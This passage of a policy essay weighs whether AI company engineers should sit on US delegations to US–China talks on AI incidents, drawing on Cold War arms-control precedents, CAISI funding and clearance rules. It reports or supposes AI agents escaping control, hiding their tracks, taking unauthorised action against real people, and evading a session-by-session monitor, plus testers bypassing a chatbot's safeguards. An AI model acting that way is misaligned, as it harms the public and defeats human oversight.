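Sacks left the role in March 2026 and the White House did not replace him, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council is a federal advisory committee, so its members can get the easier kind of waiver if they are special government employees.

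### The removal of Collin Burns

The government was much less tolerant of Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and was chosen to lead CAISI in April 2026. The White House pushed him out four days into the job because of his time at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon and with Sacks. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

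The Commerce Department gave a different account. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that Burns was still in the process of joining when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

If the reports about Anthropic are right, this was a political decision rather than an application of conflict-of-interest law. Section 208 does not treat a former employer's interests as the official's own. The usual remedy would have been to bar Burns from cases involving Anthropic for a year, though that would have been awkward for the head of a body that tests Anthropic's models.

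The episode weakens the case for temporary appointments, because they work best with people who have left their companies. An engineer thinking of giving up $2 million in stock units to join the government would now have to consider that the White House might still object to their former employer. Engineers from companies on good terms with the president would face less risk, so the government's experts might come mainly from those companies.

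Fall did not stay long either. Curi and Caputo reported in July that he was resigning after three months, although a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre still had no permanent head in November, by which time the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

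### What the engineer takes back

The main objection to temporary service is that the engineer returns to their company afterwards. Someone who went back to Google after 40 days with the Treasury would know what the United States was willing to accept and what China had admitted. They might also have treated Google leniently during the talks because they knew they would soon work there again.

Supporters of temporary service reply that some legal duties continue after the engineer leaves. Under section 207, a Google engineer who worked on the Hugging Face case for the government could never lobby officials about that case on Google's behalf. The section exempts purely technical information, so the Treasury could still arrange to call the engineer in an emergency.

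But the ban covers only attempts to influence the government. The engineer could still tell colleagues at Google how officials thought about such cases, as long as the information was not classified. The permanent ban also covers only cases with specific parties, so it would not apply to a general agreement on which incidents to report.

Another part of section 207 comes closer to meeting the objection. For one year, people who worked on an ongoing trade or treaty negotiation may not use certain confidential information from it to advise anyone else about it, even in private. However, this rule covers only treaties that need the Senate's consent and trade agreements under a 1988 law. The US–China AI dialogue has so far produced neither. Congress could extend the rule to such talks with a short amendment.

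A special government employee counts as a federal employee, so the Trade Secrets Act would protect rival companies while the engineer was in office. It might not cover an engineer who has returned to Google.

In December 2025 Congress made it easier for engineers to return to their companies by removing section 207 from the rules for the Pentagon's exchange programme. The Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the old restrictions had put off experts, and gives the example of an engineer who now returns to a contractor with "invaluable insights and relationships". The department presents this as a benefit to both sides. Someone worried about leaks would see those insights and relationships as the problem, even though the ban on commercially valuable information still applies during the assignment.

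The Treasury could deal with part of the problem through a contract, agreed by the engineer and the company before the appointment, that bars the engineer from working on affected products or policies for a year after the last session. By then most of the technical details would be out of date, but knowledge of an unpublished agreement with China could still be valuable to the company.

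## The case for keeping company staff out of the room

If a government keeps company engineers out of closed sessions, it does not need a contract governing what they do afterwards. Supporters of this approach think that talks between rival governments about incidents and compliance work best when each side sends a few officials who answer to a single authority and have no money at stake. They accept that the companies have the facts, but think officials can get them by questioning the companies beforehand.

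The argument is most persuasive when the talks are about blame. Suppose an OpenAI agent has damaged the computers of a Chinese port, and a Chinese delegate asks whether the company ignored a warning. A US official who doesn't know can promise to find out and reply later, without giving anything away. An OpenAI engineer in the room probably does know, and the Chinese delegates are aware of that. They may take the engineer's silence as a yes, and if the engineer answers, the US government loses control of what it admits.

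### A commission of officials

The main precedent is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created to handle questions about their 1972 agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defences. The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* (1972) gave each side a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it thought necessary. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

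The regulations that the commissioners signed in May 1973 let each side invite any advisers and experts it considered necessary, so they did not exclude company staff. But the Americans who planned the commission had officials in mind. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* proposed that the commissioner hold a State Department post and the deputy a Defense Department post, with staff from both departments. Laird warned that some questions would need careful technical and policy work before anyone put them to the Soviets, partly because a challenge could reveal what American intelligence was able to see.

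Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, described the system at a secret hearing in 1979, since declassified as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each government chose how many advisers to bring, their fields and their "agencies of normal employment", a phrase that suggests Buchheim expected them to come from the government. The American advisers included a senior intelligence officer who advised the others on how to protect secret sources.

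The U.S. commissioner on the SALT Standing Consultative Commission had little freedom to improvise. A working group from several agencies prepared the facts and the options, and the president decided which questions to raise. The National Security Council's *Instructions for U.S. Commissioner, SALT Standing Consultative Commission, Geneva, April 2, 1974* (1974) is an example of the resulting orders. A company engineer would have been awkward to include in this chain of command, because the engineer's manager could also give orders.

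A small group could act quickly once its government had decided. According to minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974), the two sides in Geneva had nearly finished the procedures for dismantling missile launchers and submarines. At 10.30 pm on 18 June, the Soviet deputy phoned the US commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, to say that word had come from Moscow. Three Americans and four Soviets met at 11 pm and settled the last disputed paragraph, and the commissioners had initialled everything by 3.15 am.

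They could do this because they had been negotiating the text for months. An engineer would have been more useful earlier, when the sides were working out how much of a launch pad to destroy. An American draft from April specified an area at least 30 metres across, and the final text specified 20. Someone who had built launch pads could have advised on whether the difference mattered without leaving Washington.

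### What the commission could publish

Under the regulations, the commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners expressly agreed. The press normally learned little more than when and where it met. After the late night in June 1974, Graybeal planned to tell reporters that the sides had met for an hour on one day and two hours on the next, without mentioning the time of day, so that nobody would guess something unusual had happened.

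Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy made the exchanges more candid. The Soviets would tolerate the word "cheating" in a confidential session, but did not take it well "out in the street". The rule bound the commission, not the governments. According to Graybeal, the negotiators had made clear that neither commissioner could veto a US decision to publish. The United States published a paper on Soviet compliance in February 1978, and the Soviets objected the following month. The United States also told six congressional committees about any understandings the commission reached.

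Keeping companies out did not prevent leaks. Before a special session in early 1975, American publications speculated about Soviet violations, citing what they presented as accurate intelligence. The Soviets complained. The source was more likely an official with access to intelligence than anyone in industry.

Secrecy can also harm a company that is absent. If US officials told China in private that a Google engineer had switched off a safeguard, and they were wrong, Google might never find out and so could not correct them. A company employee in the room would have noticed the mistake. Google would also have noticed it if it had seen a draft of the statement beforehand, provided that officials stuck to the draft.

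### How the facts reached Geneva

When the Soviets asked a question, the American delegation cabled it to Washington the same day. One question concerned 177 old launchers for Atlas and Titan missiles, which the United States had taken out of service by the end of 1966. The government had since sold some of them. Officials found out what had happened to all 177, photographed some of them and sent the results to the commissioners, so none of the new owners had to go to Geneva.

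The government handled questions about company-made equipment in the same way. In 1978 the Soviets said that new American early-warning radars might help support a nationwide missile defence. Raytheon had built the radars, but the US delegation explained them, using technical information that was already largely public.

Explaining the American position did not always satisfy the Soviets. They objected to the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during building work, because these could hide a forbidden change. The United States replied that the shelters only kept the weather out, but it reduced their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979. The engineer who designed the shelters could have confirmed that they were harmless, but the Soviets wanted to see the silos, and only the government could agree to that.

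The precedent is less helpful for getting facts from an AI company. The Air Force owned the silos and the radars, so its officers could inspect them and require contractors to explain how they worked. The government does not own OpenAI's models or the logs of what they have done. Unless a law or a contract required OpenAI to answer fully, it could choose what to tell officials, who might not know what to ask for.

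Officials working from outside can also be badly wrong. In 1975, US intelligence expected the Soviets to report that six new submarine launchers had passed an agreed threshold. The Soviets, who had counted their own submarines, reported 23, and American analysts concluded that they were right. In an AI incident, only the company could count the runaway agents, and a government tester who estimated their number could make a similar mistake.

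The commission was often slow. The Soviets first tested a large new missile, the SS-19, in April 1973, but the United States did not raise it until early 1975. American analysts had needed time to work out the missile's volume, and then the agencies disagreed about how to approach the Soviets. A delay of nearly two years was tolerable because countries take years to deploy missiles, but it would be far too long in responding to a runaway AI agent.

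Buchheim and Graybeal both thought the commission had worked well, though they had run the American side of it. In the 1980s it failed to settle a dispute about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar had broken the treaty on missile defences. More engineers would probably not have helped, because the main obstacle was that Moscow would not admit the violation.

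### Scientists from the nuclear laboratories

There is no known case of a company employee attending the commission for the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* describes the commission's members as senior military, diplomatic, scientific and intelligence experts. But private employees did take part in other Cold War arms talks. In 1958, James Fisk, a senior executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, led the Western experts at a Geneva conference on detecting nuclear tests. Harold Brown was president of Caltech, a private university, while serving on the US delegation to the talks that produced the 1972 agreements.

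Staff from the nuclear weapons laboratories advised in several rounds of talks. Michael May, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, helped the team that negotiated a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and joined the US delegation to the next missile talks. The University of California ran Livermore and Los Alamos for the government, and an AT&T subsidiary ran Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, without taking a profit. So the scientists worked for contractors, but in government laboratories and on weapons only the government could buy. They held government clearances, and the Atomic Energy Act imposed criminal penalties for disclosing nuclear weapons data.

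Their most visible role was in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to know whether they could measure each other's tests accurately enough to enforce the 150-kiloton limit. Los Alamos had developed a method that used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada in August. In September, Americans, including laboratory staff, measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In 1990 the two governments signed new rules for verifying the treaty.

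Diplomats could not have done this work themselves. But the laboratories were unusually safe partners because, unlike AI companies, they had no customers to sell what they learned from the other side to.

The laboratories did have an interest in continued testing, which provided much of their work. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, met President Carter and argued against a complete test ban. Agnew later claimed they had changed Carter's mind. They didn't need a seat at the negotiations to lobby him. Similarly, if the government kept OpenAI's engineers out of a session with China, OpenAI's chief executive could still lobby the president before the delegation left.

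### The contractors at Votkinsk

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States station up to 30 inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. They checked that the factory was not shipping banned SS-20 missiles along with the SS-25s it was still allowed to make. According to an official history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, a private company, Hughes Technical Services, supplied up to 23 of the 30 inspectors under a contract worth $1.8 million.

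The government used a contractor because it wanted to keep its new inspection agency small and because the inspectors would have to live at the site. Hughes staff operated and maintained the monitoring equipment. The site commander, the deputy and the treaty specialists worked for the government. Government inspectors ran the post without Hughes for about the first six weeks, but they came in teams that changed every 15 days, according to another part of the Federation of American Scientists history.

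The Hughes manager, Jerry Porter, received more than 300 résumés from employees. In the Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians ‘Willing to Sacrifice’ Will Go to the Soviet Union*, Porter admitted that some of the people passed over were better technicians, but said the job needed people who were patient and personable. An AI company choosing an engineer for a delegation would face a similar choice, but an engineer who stayed in Washington would not need to get on with the Chinese delegates.

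The treaty's inspection protocol required inspectors, including contractors, to get their own government's permission before disclosing what they had learned, even after their assignment had ended. The individual agreements that Hughes employees signed do not appear to be public.

Hughes's parent company made radars, satellites and smaller missiles and did not compete with the Votkinsk factory for customers, so the length of a Soviet missile was of little commercial use to it. Hughes had more at stake in keeping the monitoring contract. This could have mattered in March 1990. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, in The Moscow Times, recounts that the two sides disagreed that month about whether CargoScan, an American X-ray machine, was ready to scan missiles leaving the factory. A contractor might be reluctant to admit that equipment it was paid to run was not working. There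 is no sign that this affected the dispute, but officials would have been wise to check.

Hughes did not decide what the United States would say about such disputes. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, questions during the first year went from the site to the two governments and then to a new commission in Geneva. The inspectors supplied information, and political leaders judged whether the Soviets were complying. Private employees could outnumber officials at Votkinsk by more than three to one, but the arrangement is consistent with keeping company staff out of the negotiations. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which later took over the post, also used both its own staff and contractors.

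Soviet inspectors watched a private rocket-motor factory in Magna, Utah, owned by the Hercules Corporation. The company worked with the U.S. government on a two-mile fence, and its employees received training on the treaty and on security. But the Soviets took their questions to the government's representatives at the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, these representatives coordinated the replies with their headquarters and other agencies. The two sides took more than a year to settle some matters of procedure, site preparation and housing.

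Officials can also take what they know to a company later. George Connell, one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, became a vice president at Raytheon, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Graybeal retired from the government in January 1979 and by September was working for System Planning Corporation, a defence research company. An official who heard China's admissions this year could join Anthropic next year. Keeping company staff out reduces this problem, since most officials stay in government, but does not remove it.

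### The chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because it regulates private companies that mostly make ordinary products. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and can also be used to make mustard gas. Chemical companies feared that international inspectors would learn their trade secrets, so they helped design the inspections. They advised negotiators through trade associations, opened plants for trial inspections and met government representatives at a conference in Canberra in 1989.

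The treaty protects confidential business information in several ways. For instance, a plant can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means. The inspectors also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job.

An executive council of 41 states deals with suspected violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and companies have no seat on it. American companies declare their chemicals to the Commerce Department, and the US government reports to the treaty organisation in The Hague. Companies can therefore influence the general rules without hearing what governments say to each other about a particular case.

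AI companies could similarly help decide what counts as a reportable incident. But chemical companies had years to comment before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and could test the procedures in real plants. If the US and China wrote their rules in a few months, officials would have to make a special effort to consult engineers in time.

### Engineers on call

For the AI dialogue, officials could start by sending the companies written questions several weeks before a session. They might ask how long each company keeps the logs of its agents' actions, how quickly it can shut down every copy of a model, and who can confirm a shutdown at any hour. A named manager at each company would sign the answers and would have a reason to check them first, because knowingly giving the government a false answer on an important point can be a federal crime.

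A government expert, perhaps from CAISI if it had someone suitable, would then test the answers and go to the talks. The expert would need to understand the answers well enough to explain them and to recognise a question they did not cover. One or two cleared engineers from each relevant company would wait in a government office in Washington, and the expert would send them any new question over a secure line. An official in Washington would check the engineers' reply and remove anything the other side did not need to know before the expert took the reply into the session.

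At a session in Shenzhen in November, a Chinese delegate might ask at 10 am, when it is 9 pm the previous evening in Washington, whether any copies of an escaped OpenAI agent are still running. The US delegation would ask for a break. If the engineer took 40 minutes to search the logs and the official took 20 to review the answer, the delegation could reply soon after 11. An engineer in Shenzhen would also have to search the logs or ask someone else to, so keeping the engineer in Washington would delay the reply by about 20 minutes.

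Follow-up questions would lengthen the delay. The Chinese delegate might want to know which logs the engineer had searched, how far back they went and whether the agent could have altered them. An engineer in the room could answer from memory in five minutes, whereas three more exchanges with Washington could take most of the afternoon. That would be a nuisance if the incident had happened a month earlier, but it could be dangerous if the agent were still spreading.

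Relaying answers also introduces errors. The engineer might write, "We found no copies on the machines whose logs we can see." After a review, a hurried briefing and a translation into Chinese, this could become "There are no copies." A Chinese hospital might then reconnect its network, and another copy could attack it from a rented server. The Chinese government would have good reason to wonder whether the Americans had lied.

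To reduce this risk, the expert could read out the engineer's exact sentence and have the interpreter's version checked before the delegation relied on it. Having the engineer there would remove some of the steps, but even experts in the room make mistakes. At the 1958 conference, scientists agreed on a system for detecting nuclear tests. A few months later, the United States reported new data showing that small underground explosions were harder to identify than the scientists had thought, and the Soviet side at first refused to consider the data.

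The engineers in Washington would still learn something from the questions officials asked them. If officials asked whether the agent had contacted a particular laboratory in Shanghai, the OpenAI engineer could guess that the laboratory had reported a problem. Officials could instead ask for every address the agent had contacted and look for the laboratory themselves. Some questions would be too specific to disguise, so the engineers would need clearances and secrecy agreements even though they never met the Chinese delegation. But they would not hear what the United States was prepared to concede, or most of what China had said.

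During an incident, the two governments could make an exception and let engineers from both countries speak directly on a call, with an official from each side listening. The governments could limit the call to stopping the agent and have officials discuss who was to blame in a later session.

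## Whether governments have enough experts without the companies

If officials can judge an AI model and its failures by themselves, company engineers can stay out of the closed session, which avoids most of the problems with their shares, employers and clearances. Otherwise, officials need at least to be able to consult someone from the company. The US government employs people who can test advanced models, but they are few and spread across several agencies, and most have little say over the companies or the talks.

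### The gap between expertise and authority

In an analysis written before the dialogue began, Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the officials who can evaluate AI models are often not the ones with the power to make decisions. Talks on AI require technical testing, security judgment, knowledge of the industry, diplomacy and access to the president, and no American agency has all five. CAISI knows the most about testing but cannot give a company orders. The National Security Agency (NSA) has far more influence and considerable AI expertise, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for a first round of talks. The Treasury, which leads the dialogue, has a small staff and little experience with AI.

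China has a similar problem. Its foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the bodies that regulate AI. The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is a network of institutes that does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

Suppose a Chinese delegate asks whether a new American model can break into hospital software without human help. A CAISI tester might know the answer but not whether the delegation wants to give it, while a Treasury official could decide that but might not know the answer. The obvious remedy is to seat them together, so this is a better argument for putting government testers on the delegation than for putting OpenAI's engineers on it. Asia Society adds that the deepest expertise lies in small teams at the leading companies, and that any agreement will need some way to draw on them, but those teams could brief the delegation without joining it.

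The Trump administration has since tried to narrow the gap. In October 2026 it planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar". Clayton and three other officials lead a new Super Intelligence Force, but *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority. It would have to rely on other agencies' powers, or on goodwill, to get answers from a company. Critics quoted by ABC News also fear that closeness to the White House could lead officials to alter or tone down CAISI's findings to suit the industry. A delegation that passed on a softened finding might unknowingly mislead China.

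### What the Geneva talks show

Asia Society's main example is the first US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society argues that the channel failed to outlast the Biden administration mainly because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it, rather than institutions that understood advanced models and had authority over them.

This explanation is doubtful. By Asia Society's own account, the Americans in charge were the council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They were not generalists in the usual sense, though neither ran an office that tested models. The two governments' public statements afterwards also point to a political disagreement, which a model tester could not have settled. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of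 AI, including by China, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI.

The change of president is a simpler explanation for the end of the channel. Political appointees with more technical knowledge would have left too. Career testers might have stayed, but the new administration also renamed the US AI Safety Institute, where many of them worked, and changed its mandate.

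Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats could agree on that without knowing how to evaluate a model, but they would find it much harder to agree on how many copies of a runaway agent should trigger an alert.

Technical staff might also have been useful in Geneva for learning about Chinese AI, apart from any help in reaching an agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, values such talks because they show Americans where China is going with AI. A diplomat might miss what a Chinese engineer's answer revealed. No participant is known to have published a detailed account of the Geneva talks, so it is unclear whether this happened there.

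### What American testers can do

CAISI is small for its task. The first four figures below come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports the fifth, which is the view of Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law.

| CAISI's funding | Per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | $10 million |
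| The same, with half of a two-year technology loan | $15 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate of what it needs | $84 million |
| Obernolte's estimate of what it needs | Close to $100 million |

A reliable current headcount for CAISI is hard to find, but its budget sets a rough limit. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if it bought nothing else. It also has to pay for computing and managers, so it probably has fewer, unless other agencies lend it staff. The technical staff cover cyberattacks, biology, chemical weapons and foreign models. CAISI could send two of them to Shenzhen for a week, but that would leave noticeably fewer people for its other work.

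CAISI is better off in access to models than in funding. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing earlier, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that allow evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. All these agreements are voluntary. CAISI also gets some of its tests from industry. In October the AI company Scale published a benchmark for chemistry risks that it had made in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

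Outsiders now find it harder to judge how good CAISI's work is. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). ABC News reported that the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has gone further on a narrower subject. Since April 2024 it has tested whether Anthropic's models would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests began with Claude 3 Sonnet, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment. Asia Society writes that the Energy Department, which includes the NNSA, is the only part of the government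 that has run classified evaluations of such models on an ongoing basis.

The NNSA and Anthropic later built a classifier, a program that sorts harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones. It was right 96 percent of the time in early tests, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. Anthropic says the NNSA could not share its classified information and the company would not share its users' conversations, so they used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test cases.

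If the talks with China turned to nuclear misuse, NNSA scientists could probably manage without Anthropic's staff, because the hard part is knowing which facts about weapons are dangerous, and they already know that. Their expertise would give them no such advantage in explaining why an AI agent had broken into a port's computers.

### The June 2026 order

The government is also building classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring these capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model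 for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, so a developer can refuse.

Bessent's department therefore leads the dialogue and helps run the tests, so the delegation should be better informed than the one in Geneva was. But the NSA may not want its best-informed staff to discuss the results with China, since the thresholds could reveal what American cyber operations can do. Many details of the process were still confidential in August, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026).

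The order also expanded the Tech Force's hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the programme had taken on only 10 people when Trump signed the order. It has grown quickly since, but it is unclear how many of its recruits could evaluate an advanced model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers.

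For the same reasons, they would be a good place to look for delegation members. An engineer from Lincoln Laboratory would resemble the Cold War scientists from the weapons laboratories more than an employee of OpenAI would. But this engineer would not have worked with OpenAI's systems every day, and might need a week to find what an OpenAI engineer could find in an hour.

### The British institute

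With more money and staff, a government can build more expertise of its own, as Britain has done. The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and more than 100 technical staff, by its own count. Its interim director was the chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief scientist has led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the spring of 2026, its testers took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

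The institute has also investigated an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that in July 2026, agents the institute was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its security team noticed, and the institute later published an analysis of why the model had behaved that way. This is the best available evidence that government staff can investigate a runaway agent. But the agents were running on the institute's own research systems, so its staff did not have to ask a company for the records.

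The institute's staff and money did not give it a right to see models. Anthropic reportedly left it out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If Congress gave CAISI $84 million, the centre could run far more tests, but only on models that companies let it have or that anyone can download.

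### What outside testers cannot see

After an incident, the other government wants to know what the model has done, but a test only shows what the model can do under the tester's conditions. For example, the NSA could know exactly how well an OpenAI model writes attack code without knowing where the model's agents were operating on a given day.

Governments most urgently need the company's incident logs. They also need its training records, which could help experts work out why an agent hid its tracks and whether the next version is likely to do the same. A tester could make a good guess by running the model a thousand times, but could not check what the company had rewarded the model for. Testers also do not normally see models that a company is still training, so an offer of access shortly before release would not necessarily have covered the internal exercise in which an OpenAI model entered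 the Australian Medicare service.

Officials often lack information that the companies have. IFP writes that companies keep much of what they know about their models secret because of competition, and that briefings for policymakers are rare and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Several weeks after Anthropic released its Mythos model, the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they have chosen.

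Documents could fill part of the gap. A company can hand over its logs, a list of the machines an agent reached and a summary of how it trained the model. A competent tester could check these against each other and against the victim's records. This might be enough for an incident that ended a month ago.

Relying only on government experts is riskier while an incident is still going on. Suppose a log records that an agent's session "ended" at 2.05 pm. An engineer who worked on the monitoring system might know that it writes this line whenever it loses contact with an agent, even if the agent is still running elsewhere. Without a five-minute call to that engineer, a government tester could tell the delegation that the agent had stopped, and the delegation could tell China.

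### How many engineers could get a clearance

The US government could not choose freely among company engineers for its delegations, because ordinary clearances are only for US citizens. No leading AI company is known to publish the citizenship of its researchers, so the best public evidence is indirect. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China.

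A first degree is a poor guide to citizenship, because some people with American degrees came as foreign students and some with Chinese degrees have since become Americans. The sample also includes universities and is now four years old. It still allows a rough estimate that a hypothetical team of 20 would include, on average, 7.4 people with an American first degree and 12.6 with a foreign one. The percentages in the table are guesses.

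| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens among those with a US first degree | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Citizens among those with a foreign first degree | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Citizens on the team | 7.9 | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Citizens willing and able to get a clearance | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| People who could be cleared | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The middle case gives 20 × (0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.25) × 0.7, or about 7 people. The number could be higher for the engineers who run a company's servers and monitoring, since they may be more likely to be American than the researchers who publish at conferences.

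Whether seven engineers out of 20 are enough for a delegation with one or two seats depends on how the knowledge is spread. If any one of three particular engineers could explain an incident, the chance that at least one of them is among the seven is about 75 percent, but if explaining it took all three, the chance that they all are is only 3 percent. Both figures assume that an engineer's ability to get a clearance is unrelated to what the engineer knows.

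Engineers without clearances can still tell the government what they know without hearing anything classified in return. A Chinese or Canadian researcher at OpenAI could explain the logs to a cleared colleague or to a CAISI tester, who would take the explanation to the talks. The citizenship rule therefore limits who can attend much more than what the government can find out. That favours keeping company staff outside the delegation. Britain's clearance process can similarly stop experts who have not lived there long from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

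### A trial

Nobody has directly tested how well officials without company staff would handle questions about an incident, but a trial would not be hard to run.

The government could take six past incidents whose facts investigators have established, including the British institute's own, and ask the companies involved for their logs. Three groups of officials would prepare to answer questions about each incident. One group would have only the documents, another would also have an engineer on the phone, and the third would have one in the room. The groups would swap arrangements between incidents so that one unusually able group would not skew the results. Former diplomats playing the Chinese side would ask every group the same 20 questions.

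Judges who knew the facts would then count each group's correct answers, false assurances and accidental disclosures, and time its answers. If the groups with a phone did about as well as those with an engineer beside them, the government would have little reason to give company staff a seat. If the groups with a phone gave many more false assurances, or took hours longer while an agent was spreading, the case for a seat would be much stronger. Six incidents would be enough to detect only large differences, but a small difference would hardly justify letting a company's employee hear what China says in confidence.

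A federally funded research centre could run the trial, since CAISI and the companies would both have a stake in the result. The companies would have to agree to hand over their logs. If they refused, it would be useful to learn that before an emergency.

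## Whether secrecy duties can keep information from rival companies

Suppose the US government takes a Google engineer to a closed session with China. One item concerns an OpenAI agent that broke into a Chinese shipping company's booking system, and the engineer is there to help officials judge whether OpenAI's explanation makes sense. Within an hour, the engineer learns two things that OpenAI has never published. Training the model took 3 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations (its training compute). OpenAI's monitoring program checked each of the agent's sessions separately, so it missed the break-in, which was spread over 40 short sessions.

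Officials collect every paper at the door, but both facts are easy to remember. The compute figure would be valuable to Google. If one chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the training took about 830 million chip-hours, or 350,000 chips running for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $1.7 billion. If Google had needed twice as much compute for an equally good model, it would also learn that OpenAI had found a more efficient method and that the method was worth looking for.

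Knowing that the safeguard failed could save Google time. If a team there were about to spend six months building a monitor that also works session by session, the engineer could stop the project by saying "I doubt this will catch much" in a planning meeting. Nobody else in the meeting would know that anything had leaked, and the engineer might not fully realise it either.

Which law applies depends on what the engineer does and whether they attended as a private adviser or as a temporary official.

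| What the engineer does at Google | Private adviser | Temporary official still in post |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a manager OpenAI's training compute | Trade-secret law, if the engineer had a duty of secrecy | The same, plus the Trade Secrets Act |
| Describes the safeguard after officials have classified it | Standard Form 312, trade-secret law and possibly criminal law | The same, plus the Trade Secrets Act |
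| Steers a team away from a similar safeguard without saying why | Trade-secret law, in theory | The same, plus ethics rules on using non-public information |
| Mentions that officials seemed worried | Only a government secrecy agreement that covers it | Ethics rules on non-public information |

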